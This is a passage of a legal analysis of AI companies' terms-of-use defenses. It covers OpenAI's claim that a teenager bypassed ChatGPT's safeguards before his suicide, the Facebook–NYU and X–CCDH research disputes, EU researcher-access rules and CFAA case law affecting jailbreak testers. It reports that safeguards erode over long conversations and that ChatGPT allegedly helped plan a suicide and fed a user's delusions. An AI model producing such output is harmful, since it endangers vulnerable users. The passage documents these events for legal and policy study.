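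A breach of the terms has some relevance, because someone who reads a clear warning, understands it and deliberately evades it bears more responsibility than someone who never saw it. But the jury would have to find that Adam did this, and few people read terms of use. It would also have to judge him against a reasonably careful 16-year-old with his knowledge and experience, not an adult. The parents would presumably add that the crisis the safeguards were meant to handle had impaired his judgment.

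### What a 16-year-old can agree to

In California, people under 18 can make most contracts but can also cancel, or "disaffirm," them. Under section 6710 of the state's Family Code, they can do so until they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterward. If a minor dies within that period, the heirs or personal representative can cancel the contract instead. The Raines could therefore probably cancel their son's agreement with OpenAI, including any clause that limited the company's liability.

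OpenAI's argument about parental consent makes the contract look even weaker. If Adam needed his parents' permission to use ChatGPT and didn't have it, OpenAI can hardly treat him as fully bound by the other terms. Some courts have refused to let minors keep a contract's benefits while rejecting its burdens, but the Raines are not asking for anything the contract promised. The wrongful-death claim also belongs to the parents themselves, who are not bound by the terms merely because their son accepted them.

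Even if the contract were canceled, OpenAI could still show that Adam saw a particular warning and ignored it, which a jury might consider when dividing the blame. Keeping the contract would not fully protect the company either, because manufacturers owe their customers a reasonably safe product regardless of the contract's terms. In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), the California Supreme Court held that a car dealer could not escape strict liability by limiting its warranty in the sales contract.

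For the consent rule to work as a defense, breaking it must also have contributed to the death. Parents who had to approve an account might have supervised it and noticed what was happening, but the complaint alleges that OpenAI did not verify ages, and the company introduced parental controls only after the suit. If the rule depended on a teenager volunteering that he was under 18, it could do little to involve his parents.

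### When every failure proves a breach

The rule against bypassing safeguards raises a logical problem. TechCrunch's *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that OpenAI argued Adam had violated its terms by getting around the guardrails.

Taken as a complete defense, the argument is that a user who gets a dangerous answer must have bypassed the safeguard meant to prevent it. The terms forbid this, so the user would have misused the product, and the company would not be responsible for the resulting harm. On this reasoning no safeguard could ever be defective, because each failure would prove that a user had broken the rules. A company with a useless safeguard would be as well protected as one with an excellent safeguard, and perhaps better, since more of its users would be in breach.

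A child-resistant medicine bottle shows the problem with this defense. If a toddler opens the bottle, the manufacturer can't defend the cap by pointing to a label that forbids children to open it, because the cap is there to stop children who try. The manufacturer could reasonably argue that the child used a power drill, or that no affordable cap would have held, but those arguments depend on the cap and what the child did to it, not on the label.

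The same approach separates OpenAI's good arguments from its circular one, by checking whether each would still hold if OpenAI had never written the rule. If Adam had been suicidal for years before he first used ChatGPT, that bears on what caused his death whether or not any terms existed. If he told the model a lie that would have deceived any well-designed system, a better design might not have saved him. It would also matter whether he invented the pretext or the model suggested it. But if the argument is only that he was not allowed to get past the safeguards, it fails without the rule.

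California's older case law gives OpenAI some help on causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeals court held that someone who negligently causes another person's distress is not liable for that person's suicide if the person understood the act and could control it, but can be liable if the negligence produced an uncontrollable impulse. It is less clear how the rule would apply to a defective product, particularly one that allegedly supplied information as well as causing distress. Still, this is a serious argument about what ChatGPT did to Adam, and OpenAI can make it without mentioning its terms.

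The meaning of "bypass" is also a problem. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows longer. A user can therefore get past them just by continuing to talk, and may not know it. Calling that a violation would make ordinary use of the product a breach of contract.

OpenAI also had chances to use its rules to protect Adam. Its terms allowed it to restrict his account, and if the complaint is accurate, its own software had flagged hundreds of his messages. A ban was not obviously the right response, because cutting off a suicidal teenager could have done harm, but the company could have had a person review the conversations or tried to reach his parents. Bans on fraudsters protect people because the company acts while the fraud is still going on. Citing the rule afterward protected nobody except possibly OpenAI, which makes it a case of shield use, although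 the lawyers had a duty to defend their client and may only have meant to include every available argument.

### The other lawsuits

By early 2026, the Raines' suit was one of twelve in California's courts over harm that plaintiffs blamed on ChatGPT. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate the cases under a single judge. OpenAI supported the request, and the Raines, whose suit was the oldest, opposed it. The order also paused the cases, including any further proceedings on whether the complaints were legally sufficient, until that judge was in place. The state's Judicial Council then sent the cases to San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*.

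Coordination makes the treatment of misuse in one case matter more for the others. The plaintiffs who requested coordination told the court in November 2025 that they expected OpenAI to raise "the same defenses in all eight cases" then at issue. This was a prediction made before OpenAI had answered the Raines, and it doesn't show that OpenAI had cited its terms against the other families. Several of those plaintiffs are adults suing over their own injuries, so the parental-consent rule would not help OpenAI against them, and they could not cancel their contracts on grounds of age.

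OpenAI has used a different argument in a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company told a federal court in Florida that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. This argument is also about foreseeability, but it avoids the circularity because it does not depend on whether the gunman broke a contract.

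In another federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions before he killed his mother and himself. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026 to dismiss or pause the suit. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he refused because parallel proceedings in state court would not resolve all the claims. The ruling left the question of misuse open. The case also shows a limit of the defense. Soelberg had accepted OpenAI's terms, but his mother was not the one using ChatGPT, and nothing she had agreed to could excuse the company for her death.

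Megan Garcia filed the first US wrongful-death suit against a chatbot company in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, and Google. In May 2025, the judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide how much responsibility Setzer bore.

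*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and that private plaintiffs filed five more complaints around the same time. OpenAI will find it harder to cite its terms against the states, which sue to enforce their own laws and never accepted a contract with the company. The private suits include one by the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families in the San Francisco court as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

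## Facebook, X and the researchers and journalists who collected data against the rules

In the disputes over Midjourney, ChatGPT and Claude, no judge or regulator has ruled on whether the company was using its rules to suppress criticism. Two disputes over social media got further. In 2021, Facebook banned a team of university researchers on privacy grounds, and a US regulator publicly rejected part of its explanation. In 2024, a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by X, formerly Twitter, concluding that the company was suing over bad publicity rather than its terms of service. Both companies relied on a ban on scraping, the use of software to copy information from a website in bulk.

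### How volunteers collected Facebook's political ads

New York University's engineering school launched the Ad Observatory in September 2020 to study political advertising on Facebook. It had recruited more than 6,500 volunteers by late October, according to Fox Business' *Facebook seeks shutdown of NYU research into political ad targeting* (2020). Each volunteer installed Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them and sent the copies to the researchers, who added them to a public database. The extension also copied the explanation that Facebook gives users who click "Why am I seeing this ad?"

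Facebook already had a public archive, the Ad Library, where anyone could look up which ads were running and who was behind them. Techdirt's *Facebook's Threat To NYU Researchers Is A Mistake* (2020) pointed out that the library did not show how advertisers had targeted their ads. If a campaign promised one thing to retirees and the opposite to students, a reader could find both ads but not learn which group each one targeted. The volunteers' copies helped supply that information.

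The team soon found that Facebook had left some political ads unlabeled, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Tells NYU To Halt Political Research Project*. Such omissions are hard to discover from the company's own records, because an ad that Facebook has not recognized as political will not appear in its lists of political ads. Laura Edelson, the doctoral student who led the research, later said that the team had also identified misinformation in political ads and studied whether Facebook was amplifying partisan falsehoods.

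### The ban and the reasons for it

Mike Clark, a product management director at Facebook, wrote that the company had warned the researchers in the summer of 2020, before they launched the tool. On October 16, less than three weeks before the presidential election, Facebook told them by email to shut down the extension and delete the data by November 30. It said they might otherwise face "additional enforcement action", according to NYU Local's *Facebook Demands Shutdown of NYU Research on Political Ads Targeting*. Edelson publicly refused, saying people had a right to know how political ads were targeted.

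After months of talks, Facebook disabled the team's accounts, apps and pages in August 2021. Clark (2021) explained the decision in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*. He wrote that the researchers had programmed the extension to evade Facebook's detection systems, and that it collected usernames, profile links and other details, some of them not public. It also gathered data about people who had never installed it or agreed to take part. Facebook had offered the team a dataset on the targeting of 2020 election ads, which Clark called more comprehensive than their own, but they had declined it.

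The claim about people who had not agreed is the most serious of these, since volunteers can agree to share only their own data. Damon McCoy, the professor who worked with Edelson, answered that these "users" were advertisers who had already made their ads public, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Members of the U.S. Senate (2021) wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that independent researchers had confirmed that the extension collected nothing outside the frame of the ad and could not collect personal posts. They asked what evidence Facebook had that the project had exposed anyone's private information.

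Andy Sellars, a technology lawyer, disputed even the word "scraping." *Facebook's threat to the NYU Ad Observatory* (Sellars, 2020) called the project an ethical form of data collection. A program that crawls a website on its own differs from one that records what a consenting person is already looking at. But Facebook's terms could prohibit both, so the difference affects how much harm the tool did, not whether the team broke the rules.

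Facebook's offer of data was reasonable for some purposes. A researcher comparing how two campaigns targeted their ads might well have preferred Facebook's larger dataset. But data that Facebook assembled could not serve as an independent check on Facebook, for the same reason that an auditor does not rely only on the accounts a company prepares.

The ban affected more than the extension. Edelson said the team had also used its access to uncover flaws in the Ad Library, as Gordon reported for the Associated Press. Facebook could have tried to block the extension and left the researchers' accounts open.

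### What the Federal Trade Commission wrote

Clark wrote that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". The order came from a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. Facebook had paid a record $5 billion over alleged privacy violations and accepted restrictions on how it handled people's data. Many readers would have taken Clark to mean that the order required the ban, though he did not quite say so.

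The FTC objected within days. Samuel Levine, the acting head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote to Zuckerberg on August 5, 2021. His letter, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (Levine, 2021), said that Facebook's "insinuation" about the decree was inaccurate, as the company had since acknowledged. He wrote that the order "does not bar Facebook from creating exceptions for good-faith research", and that he would have told the company so if it had contacted the bureau first. He also hoped that Facebook was not invoking privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims".

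After the letter, Facebook could no longer suggest that the government had left it no choice but to ban the researchers, although one of its executives had been citing the same order in defense of its demands since October 2020. The letter left Facebook's other justifications intact. Levine did not find that the researchers had followed its terms, and he wrote that the FTC's role was not to settle individual disputes. Facebook was still free to ban them. If an AI company bans a tester and blames a regulation, people can likewise check that claim by asking the regulator.

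The evidence on Facebook's motive is mixed. Facebook had objected before the extension produced any results, so it was not simply retaliating against findings it disliked. But Edelson said Facebook was silencing the team because its work drew attention to problems (quoted in Ingram, 2021, *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules*). Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research*, written by someone who had discussed such projects with Facebook employees for years, acknowledges the privacy argument but concludes that the company was also considering its reputation and finances. Both motives can be real, and Facebook had more reason than most companies to be cautious because it had just paid $5 billion over privacy.

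Facebook's reasoning about the university's browser tool could also apply to journalists, some of whom collected data in similar ways. The Markup (2021), a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology companies, condemned the ban and pointed to its own Citizen Browser project, which gathered data from a panel of Facebook users. That project had found that Facebook was still recommending political groups after telling Congress that it would stop.

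### The platforms' best argument

Facebook's caution came from a scandal that had also begun with an academic. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, built a Facebook quiz app in the early 2010s. About 270,000 people used it, but the app also collected data about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The friends had not agreed to this, and once the data had left Facebook, the company had no reliable way to get it back.

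The case shows why a platform can't trust people just because they are affiliated with a university. Kogan was a real academic, and many of the people whose data he took had never heard of him. A browser extension carries a further risk, because its developers can change what it collects with an update. Facebook could have been satisfied with Ad Observer in October and still have worried about later updates.

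Yet Kogan had collected the data through a channel that Facebook provided to app developers, so the safeguard that failed was Facebook's permission. He caused harm by taking personal information about people who had not consented and giving it to a political firm. A rule against those two acts would have stopped him without stopping a project that copied ads. Techdirt saw Facebook's threat as the predictable result of an overreaction to Cambridge Analytica, in which critics had demanded that Facebook lock down its data with little thought for who else would lose access.

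The comparison applies only partly to chatbots. A tester who jailbreaks a model from her own account normally sees only her own conversations, so the privacy argument against her is weak. It is much stronger against someone who collects other people's chats, even for a good purpose.

### X sues for its lost advertising

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a pair of affiliated nonprofits in Washington and London that publish reports about harmful content on social media. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and soon restored tens of thousands of banned accounts. *Toxic Twitter*, a report CCDH published in February 2023, estimated that ten of those accounts would bring the company up to $19 million a year in advertising revenue. CCDH collected 9,615 public tweets for the report using SNScrape, a tool that works through Twitter's search function.

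When CCDH opened a Twitter account in 2019, it accepted terms that prohibited scraping without the company's consent. X sued on July 31, 2023. It also complained about CCDH's use of data from Brandwatch, which sells companies tools for analyzing social media posts and had a license to use X's data. CCDH was not a Brandwatch customer. X alleged that the group had borrowed a login from the European Climate Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit, and used it for a 2021 report on opponents of vaccines and a 2022 article disputing Musk's claim that hate speech had fallen.

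The borrowed login is harder to defend than the scraping, since anyone could read the tweets but only paying customers could use Brandwatch. If X's account is right, CCDH bypassed a restriction that had nothing to do with hiding hate speech. But X sought damages mainly for lost advertising, not for the price of a subscription or the cost of securing the data. It demanded "at least tens of millions of dollars" because at least eight advertisers had paused their spending after seeing CCDH's publications, and at least five more had put off planned campaigns.

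X's claim therefore depended on a long chain of events in which CCDH scraped the tweets and wrote a report, advertisers read it and stopped buying ads, and X lost revenue. At a hearing in February 2024, X conceded that it had alleged no damages that would have occurred if CCDH had scraped the tweets and told no one.

That concession comes close to showing that X would not have sued over a flattering report. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and two other groups argued in a brief supporting CCDH that X would have had no damages to claim and no lawsuit to bring if the report had praised it.

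### Why the judge dismissed the case

Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the suit on March 25, 2024. Near the start, his *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024) states with unusual bluntness, "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." The legal reasons that follow are more technical and would apply even to a company with better motives.

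One reason comes from ordinary contract law, under which someone who breaks a contract normally owes only the losses both sides could have foreseen when they made it. Breyer cited the classic English case, *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late. The carrier did not have to pay for the mill's lost profits, because nobody had told him the mill could not run without it. In 2019, CCDH could not have foreseen that Musk would buy Twitter, that he would restore banned accounts, or that a report about them would drive away advertisers. X replied that its terms warned users that its policies could change. Breyer answered that this reasoning would make every loss foreseeable, since any policy can change.

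The other main reason was the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. A company can sue for defamation over damaging statements, but it must prove they were false. A public figure must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. X called CCDH's reports misleading but did not sue for defamation. Breyer found that X wanted compensation for damage to its reputation without meeting those requirements.

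Courts have had to separate losses caused by how a person got information from losses caused by what readers thought of it. Breyer relied on several earlier decisions to make this distinction.

| Case | What the plaintiff had lost | Could it recover without suing for defamation? |
|---|---|---|
| *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) | A source's job, after newspapers broke a promise not to name him | Yes, because publishing his name was itself the broken promise |
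| *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999) | A grocery chain's sales and goodwill, after an undercover television report | No, because viewers' reactions caused the loss |
| *Planned Parenthood v. Newman* (2022) | Money spent on security after activists infiltrated its events and filmed staff | Yes, because it would probably have needed the security even without the videos |
| *X v. CCDH* (2024) | Advertising revenue | No, because advertisers were reacting to the report |

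X then proposed to add other losses, including dozens of hours its staff had spent investigating and the cost of new measures against scraping. Breyer agreed that these would not raise the same constitutional problem. But he did not believe that collecting 9,615 public tweets with Twitter's own search tool had put anyone's security at risk, or that CCDH could have expected X to spend so much in response. CCDH's report had already described what it took and how. Breyer contrasted the case with another of X's lawsuits, in which X accused the company Bright Data of scraping millions of records and straining its servers.

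Breyer also rejected the claims over Brandwatch. X accused CCDH of causing Brandwatch to break its contract with X, but X had said in its complaint that Brandwatch did not know about the borrowed login. The CFAA claim failed because X had not alleged the kind of technological harm the law requires. Breyer refused to let X rewrite its contract claim, partly because he suspected X wanted to prolong the case and run up CCDH's costs.

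Breyer decided that X could not recover these damages, but he did not decide whether CCDH had broken the ban on scraping or whether such a ban is enforceable against researchers. Under this ruling, an AI company could still close a tester's account, and it could still sue over direct costs, such as those of handling large numbers of automated requests.

A company might also try to make reputational harm foreseeable by naming it in its terms. Anthropic's consumer terms already mention "reputational harms", so a user could hardly claim she had never considered them. But such a clause would not remove the constitutional objection, and California courts have long refused to award damages for injury to reputation in contract cases.

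### A law against suits meant to silence people

California's anti-SLAPP law helped CCDH win so early. A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is meant to burden a critic with legal costs whether or not the plaintiff can win. The law lets the defendant ask the judge to strike the claims before the expensive exchange of evidence begins.

The defendant must first show that the claims arise from speech on a public issue or from activity that furthers such speech. X argued that it was suing over data collection, not the reports. Judge Breyer replied that gathering information for a report is newsgathering, which the law also protects, and that at this step it doesn't matter whether the defendant did so improperly. The plaintiff must then show a reasonable probability of winning, and X could not.

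This order of proof matters for researchers who have broken a company's terms. If a breach were enough to lose the law's protection, a company could forbid research in its terms and then sue anyone who published. Because the judge considers the breach only at the second step, the company has to show a real claim, including damages the law allows.

Early dismissal also matters because the threat of a lawsuit affects people who are never sued. Breyer cited a survey of 167 academics and researchers that found more than 100 studies of X had been canceled, stalled or redirected. Over half of those interviewed said they feared a lawsuit over their findings or data. Fear of litigation was probably not the only cause, since X had cut off cheap access to its data in 2023. But a researcher with no legal budget has good reason to choose another topic.

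The law has become less useful in federal court since CCDH won. On October 9, 2025, in *Gopher Media v. Melone*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that defendants who lose an anti-SLAPP motion can no longer appeal immediately. Turner, Laidman and colleagues (2025), in *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal*, explain that this overturned a 2003 rule. The judges did not decide whether defendants may use the state law in federal court. Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Takes Sting Out of California Anti-SLAPP Law Again* notes that California's own courts now offer much stronger protection, though a winning defendant can still recover substantial legal fees in federal court. If Breyer ruled against CCDH today, the group would probably have to go through the exchange of evidence, and perhaps a trial, before it could appeal.

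The law also does not apply abroad. X separately sued Media Matters, another nonprofit, in the United States and abroad after it reported on ads appearing beside extremist posts. In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit overturned an order blocking X's suits in Ireland and Singapore because Media Matters had waited too long to seek it, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). Media Matters said it had already spent millions of dollars fighting X.

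An anti-SLAPP law would not have helped Edelson and McCoy against the ban, since Facebook had closed their accounts and had not sued them.

### The appeal

X appealed in 2024, and the case has moved slowly since. The company argues that Breyer rewrote its complaint. MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024) quotes X's reply brief as describing "vanilla breach of contract and tortious interference claims for economic damages". CCDH answers that the complaint is about CCDH's reports, whatever X calls its claims. X also contends that CCDH was engaged in activism, not newsgathering, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. It would be risky for a court to adopt that distinction, because campaign groups do much useful research and a company can describe almost any persistent critic as an activist.

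The ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University asked the appeals court to go further than Breyer had. In their brief (EFF, 2024), they argue that California law voids contract terms that chill speech on matters of public interest, so X can't enforce its ban on scraping against journalists and researchers like CCDH. A ruling on those grounds would help AI testers much more than a ruling on damages. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, and a tester could cite the decision against a circumvention clause. The comparison would not be exact, since scraping public tweets collects what anyone could already read, while a jailbreak can produce something dangerous.

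The appeals court heard arguments on September 30, 2026, more than three years after X sued. The Knight First Amendment Institute lists the case as awaiting a decision. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, one judge questioned X's theory of contract damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. Judges sometimes ask hard questions of the side they end up supporting, so these questions are weak evidence of how the court will rule.

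### A legal right to the data in Europe

Even a complete victory for CCDH would leave X free to block its tools and close its accounts. In the European Union, by contrast, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires the largest platforms and search engines to give data to qualified researchers studying "systemic risks". These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or children. The European Commission designates the services covered, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

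The law provides two kinds of access.

| | Data anyone can see on the service | Data held inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Researchers, including those at nonprofits, who are independent of commercial interests | Researchers at a recognized research organization who meet the same test of independence |
| What they must do | Disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it | The same, and also commit to publishing their results free of charge |
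| Who handles the request | The company | A national regulator, which approves the researcher and sends the company a formal request |

The company can ask the regulator to change a request for internal data only by saying that it does not have the data, or that handing it over would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It cannot refuse because the data would be embarrassing. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. The arrangement also applies the main lesson of Cambridge Analytica, because someone other than the researcher or the company checks how the researcher will protect people's data.

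Edelson's team could plausibly have qualified under either heading if it had been studying European elections, and CCDH might have qualified for the public data. Commercial newsrooms would find it harder because applicants must be independent of commercial interests, and a freelance artist like Southen would probably not qualify. Approval for internal data also takes time, so the procedure poorly suits a reporter with a deadline or a researcher who wants to study an election already under way.

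In July 2025, the Commission adopted detailed rules for internal data, which established a common procedure and an online portal for applications. They took effect on October 29. Enforcement so far has mostly concerned public data. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get such data. On December 5, it fined X €120 million for three violations, including obstructing researchers. Among other things, the Commission objected that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from scraping its public data. X had previously sued a nonprofit in California for breaking a rule of this kind.

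### Whether the right extends to chatbots

Article 40 covers search engines and online platforms, and does not mention chatbots. An online platform stores what its users post and distributes it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot does not fit that description well, because the company's model writes the answers and nobody else sees them. Grok's public replies on X are easier to include, since they appear on a platform that the Commission has already designated.

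Researchers are more likely to gain access through ChatGPT's search feature. OpenAI reported that the feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. But the duties apply only once the Commission designates a service, and a designation limited to search could leave out conversations in which someone asks for advice or companionship without triggering a web search.

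Where the law did apply, researchers would gain most from the right to internal data. They could ask for a sample of conversations, stripped of identifying details, to measure how often a safeguard fails in ordinary use. The New York Times needed a lawsuit and a series of court orders to get such a sample from OpenAI. But records of past conversations contain only what users have already asked. A researcher who wants to know how a new model would answer a suicidal teenager still has to put the questions to it herself, and Article 40 does not clearly stop the company from closing her account when she does.

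## How US computer-fraud and copyright law came to treat breaches of terms

American researchers have no equivalent of Article 40, and for years they risked legal action as well as a closed account when they broke a company's rules. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act carries prison sentences, and prosecutors sometimes read it as making a breach of a website's terms a federal crime. Section 1201 of US copyright law bans breaking digital locks, and it was unclear whether a chatbot's safeguards counted as digital locks. Both risks have shrunk a great deal since 2009 but remain.

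### Two phrases from 1986

The CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and obtains information by doing so. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope Of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) explains that the same words create both criminal and civil liability, so a company can also sue under the statute. The basic offense is a misdemeanor with up to a year in prison, but it can become a felony with up to five years if the person acted for financial gain or to further another crime.

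"Without authorization" describes an outsider with no permission to use the computer, such as someone who logs in with a stolen password. "Exceeds authorized access" describes an insider, and the statute defines it as using authorized access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter".

Congress did not define "authorization", however, and website owners routinely put conditions on permission to use their sites, such as requiring users to give their real names or be over a certain age. If those conditions set the limits of authorization, anyone who knowingly breaks one commits a federal offense, and the company's lawyers decide which conduct is criminal.

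### A fake boy on MySpace

Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles used this reading against Lori Drew, a Missouri mother. In 2006, Drew and two others created a profile for a fictional 16-year-old boy on the social network MySpace and used it to befriend Megan Meier, a 13-year-old neighbor who had fallen out with Drew's daughter. The messages turned cruel, and Megan killed herself. Missouri prosecutors found no state law that covered what Drew had done. The federal prosecutors charged her under the CFAA because MySpace had its servers in California and its terms required truthful registration details.

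A jury convicted Drew of misdemeanors in November 2008, but Judge George Wu threw out the verdict the following August in *United States v. Drew* (2009). He accepted that a deliberate breach of terms could fit the words of the statute, but held that this reading would make the law unconstitutionally vague, because people don't expect a breach of contract to be a crime and because a website's owner would in effect decide what was criminal. MySpace required its users to be at least 14, so on the prosecutors' theory Megan could have been breaking federal law too.

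Wu's decision did not bind other courts, and the federal appeals courts disagreed with one another. In 2010, the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, upheld the conviction of a Social Security employee who had looked up women he knew in the agency's database. In 2012, the Ninth Circuit rejected criminal liability for employees who broke their employer's rules on using its computers. Because of this split, a researcher's legal risk over the next decade depended partly on where she worked.

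### Researchers ask a court for an answer

Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to know whether hiring websites treated job seekers differently by race or sex. They planned to create fictitious applicants and employers and compare how the sites' algorithms ranked people who differed in only one respect. Civil rights groups have long tested landlords in much the same way, by sending a Black applicant and a white one to ask about the same apartment. But the test required giving the websites false information, which their terms prohibited.

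With the ACLU's help, they and several others sued the federal government in 2016, arguing that the CFAA violated the First Amendment by making their research a crime. The government answered that it had no plans to prosecute them. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates concluded that breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA. He therefore dismissed the case as moot and did not decide the First Amendment question.

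The researchers got the ruling they needed, but it came from a single trial judge in Washington. Because they had sued the government and not the hiring sites, the sites could still delete the fictitious accounts or sue for breach of contract.

### Gates up or gates down

The Supreme Court took up the issue in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Cumming, Georgia. Short of money, Van Buren asked an acquaintance, Andrew Albo, for a loan. Albo secretly recorded the conversation, according to LexPlug's *Van Buren v. United States*. The FBI then had Albo offer Van Buren about $5,000 to look up a woman's license plate in a police database. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own valid login. Department rules allowed searches only for police work, and a jury convicted him under the CFAA.

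On June 3, 2021, the Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. Much of the argument was about the word "so" in the phrase "not entitled so to obtain". The government read it to cover the circumstances in which information is obtained, so an officer who may look up plates for police work would not be entitled to look them up for money. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, read it to refer only to obtaining the information through a computer the person is authorized to use. Under her reading, an employee violates the CFAA by opening a folder that is off-limits to her, whatever her reason, but not by opening a permitted folder for a forbidden reason.

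Barrett called this "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", as quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*. She also warned that under the government's reading "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens are criminals", since employees often break workplace rules by sending personal email or reading the news. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* notes her further objection that guilt could depend on how an employer had phrased its policy. "Use the database only for police work" and "do not access the database except for police work" mean the same thing, but the first is worded as a limit on use and the second as a limit on access.

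Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito. He argued that in ordinary English and in property law, permission often depends on purpose. A parking valet, for example, may drive a customer's car to the garage but not take it for a joyride. Thomas was not troubled that his reading would cover trivial conduct, noting that federal law already makes it a crime to take a single grain of sand from the National Mall. The valet example is a good answer to the majority's reading of the words, but a weaker one to the worry that his reading would make millions of people criminals, because valets know what they may do with a car and few people know what a website's terms contain.

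In a footnote to the majority opinion, Barrett left open whether gates must be technical or can also consist of "limits contained in contracts or policies". A company could try to use that opening by stating in its terms that nobody may access its chatbot to test it. But an analysis in Lawfare points to the next footnote, which suggests that the legal test may depend on authentication, such as a password check. On that view, a sentence in the terms would not be a gate.

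The decision may also explain why OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking but did not sue over it. The newspaper's consultant had used GPT-4 in a way OpenAI says it prohibited, much as Van Buren had used the police database. To bring a CFAA claim, OpenAI would have had to identify a part of its system that the consultant was not allowed to enter.

### The scraper that won and still lost

The startup hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles, used them to predict which employees were likely to quit, and sold the predictions to their employers. In 2017, LinkedIn ordered hiQ to stop, citing the CFAA among other laws. hiQ sued and won a preliminary injunction that preserved its access. The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in 2019 and, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*, upheld it again in April 2022. Because anyone could read the profiles without a password,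 the judges doubted that copying them counted as access "without authorization" under the CFAA.

Seven months later, the trial judge ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by hiring contractors who created fake accounts. In December 2022, hiQ, by then largely out of business, accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn.

LinkedIn therefore used its contract to get what the Ninth Circuit would not let it get under the CFAA. Courts now generally treat breaking into a computer as hacking, but not breaking a rule about how to use it. This protects a tester from prosecution for breaching a company's terms, but the company can still sue her for breach of contract, and it can close her account without a court's permission.

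Accessing a platform after being banned can also violate the CFAA. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a company that kept logging in to Facebook with its users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarizes the rule: a platform can revoke a third party's access, and continuing after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorized access. The same decision held that a breach of terms alone does not violate the CFAA, whereas defying an order sent to a specific party can.

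That distinction is dangerous for researchers who respond to a ban as Southen did, by opening another account. An automated suspension notice is not quite equivalent to a lawyer's letter, and a company suing under the CFAA must normally show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, which a few hundred prompts would hardly cause. But a company can try to make a rule-breaker's further access unauthorized by sending one unambiguous letter.

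### What prosecutors promised in 2022

On May 19, 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability" in good faith, do so in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and use what they learn primarily to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer or more secure.

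The department also listed breaches of terms that do not justify federal charges on their own. They include embellishing a dating profile, which would have been a crime under the theory used against Drew, and creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing websites, as Wilson and Mislove had wanted to do. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime section before bringing charges, according to *Department of Justice Revises Policy for Charging Cases* (Marañon, 2022). Claiming to be a researcher does not guarantee protection. The department's example of bad faith is someone who looks for flaws to extort the computers' owners.

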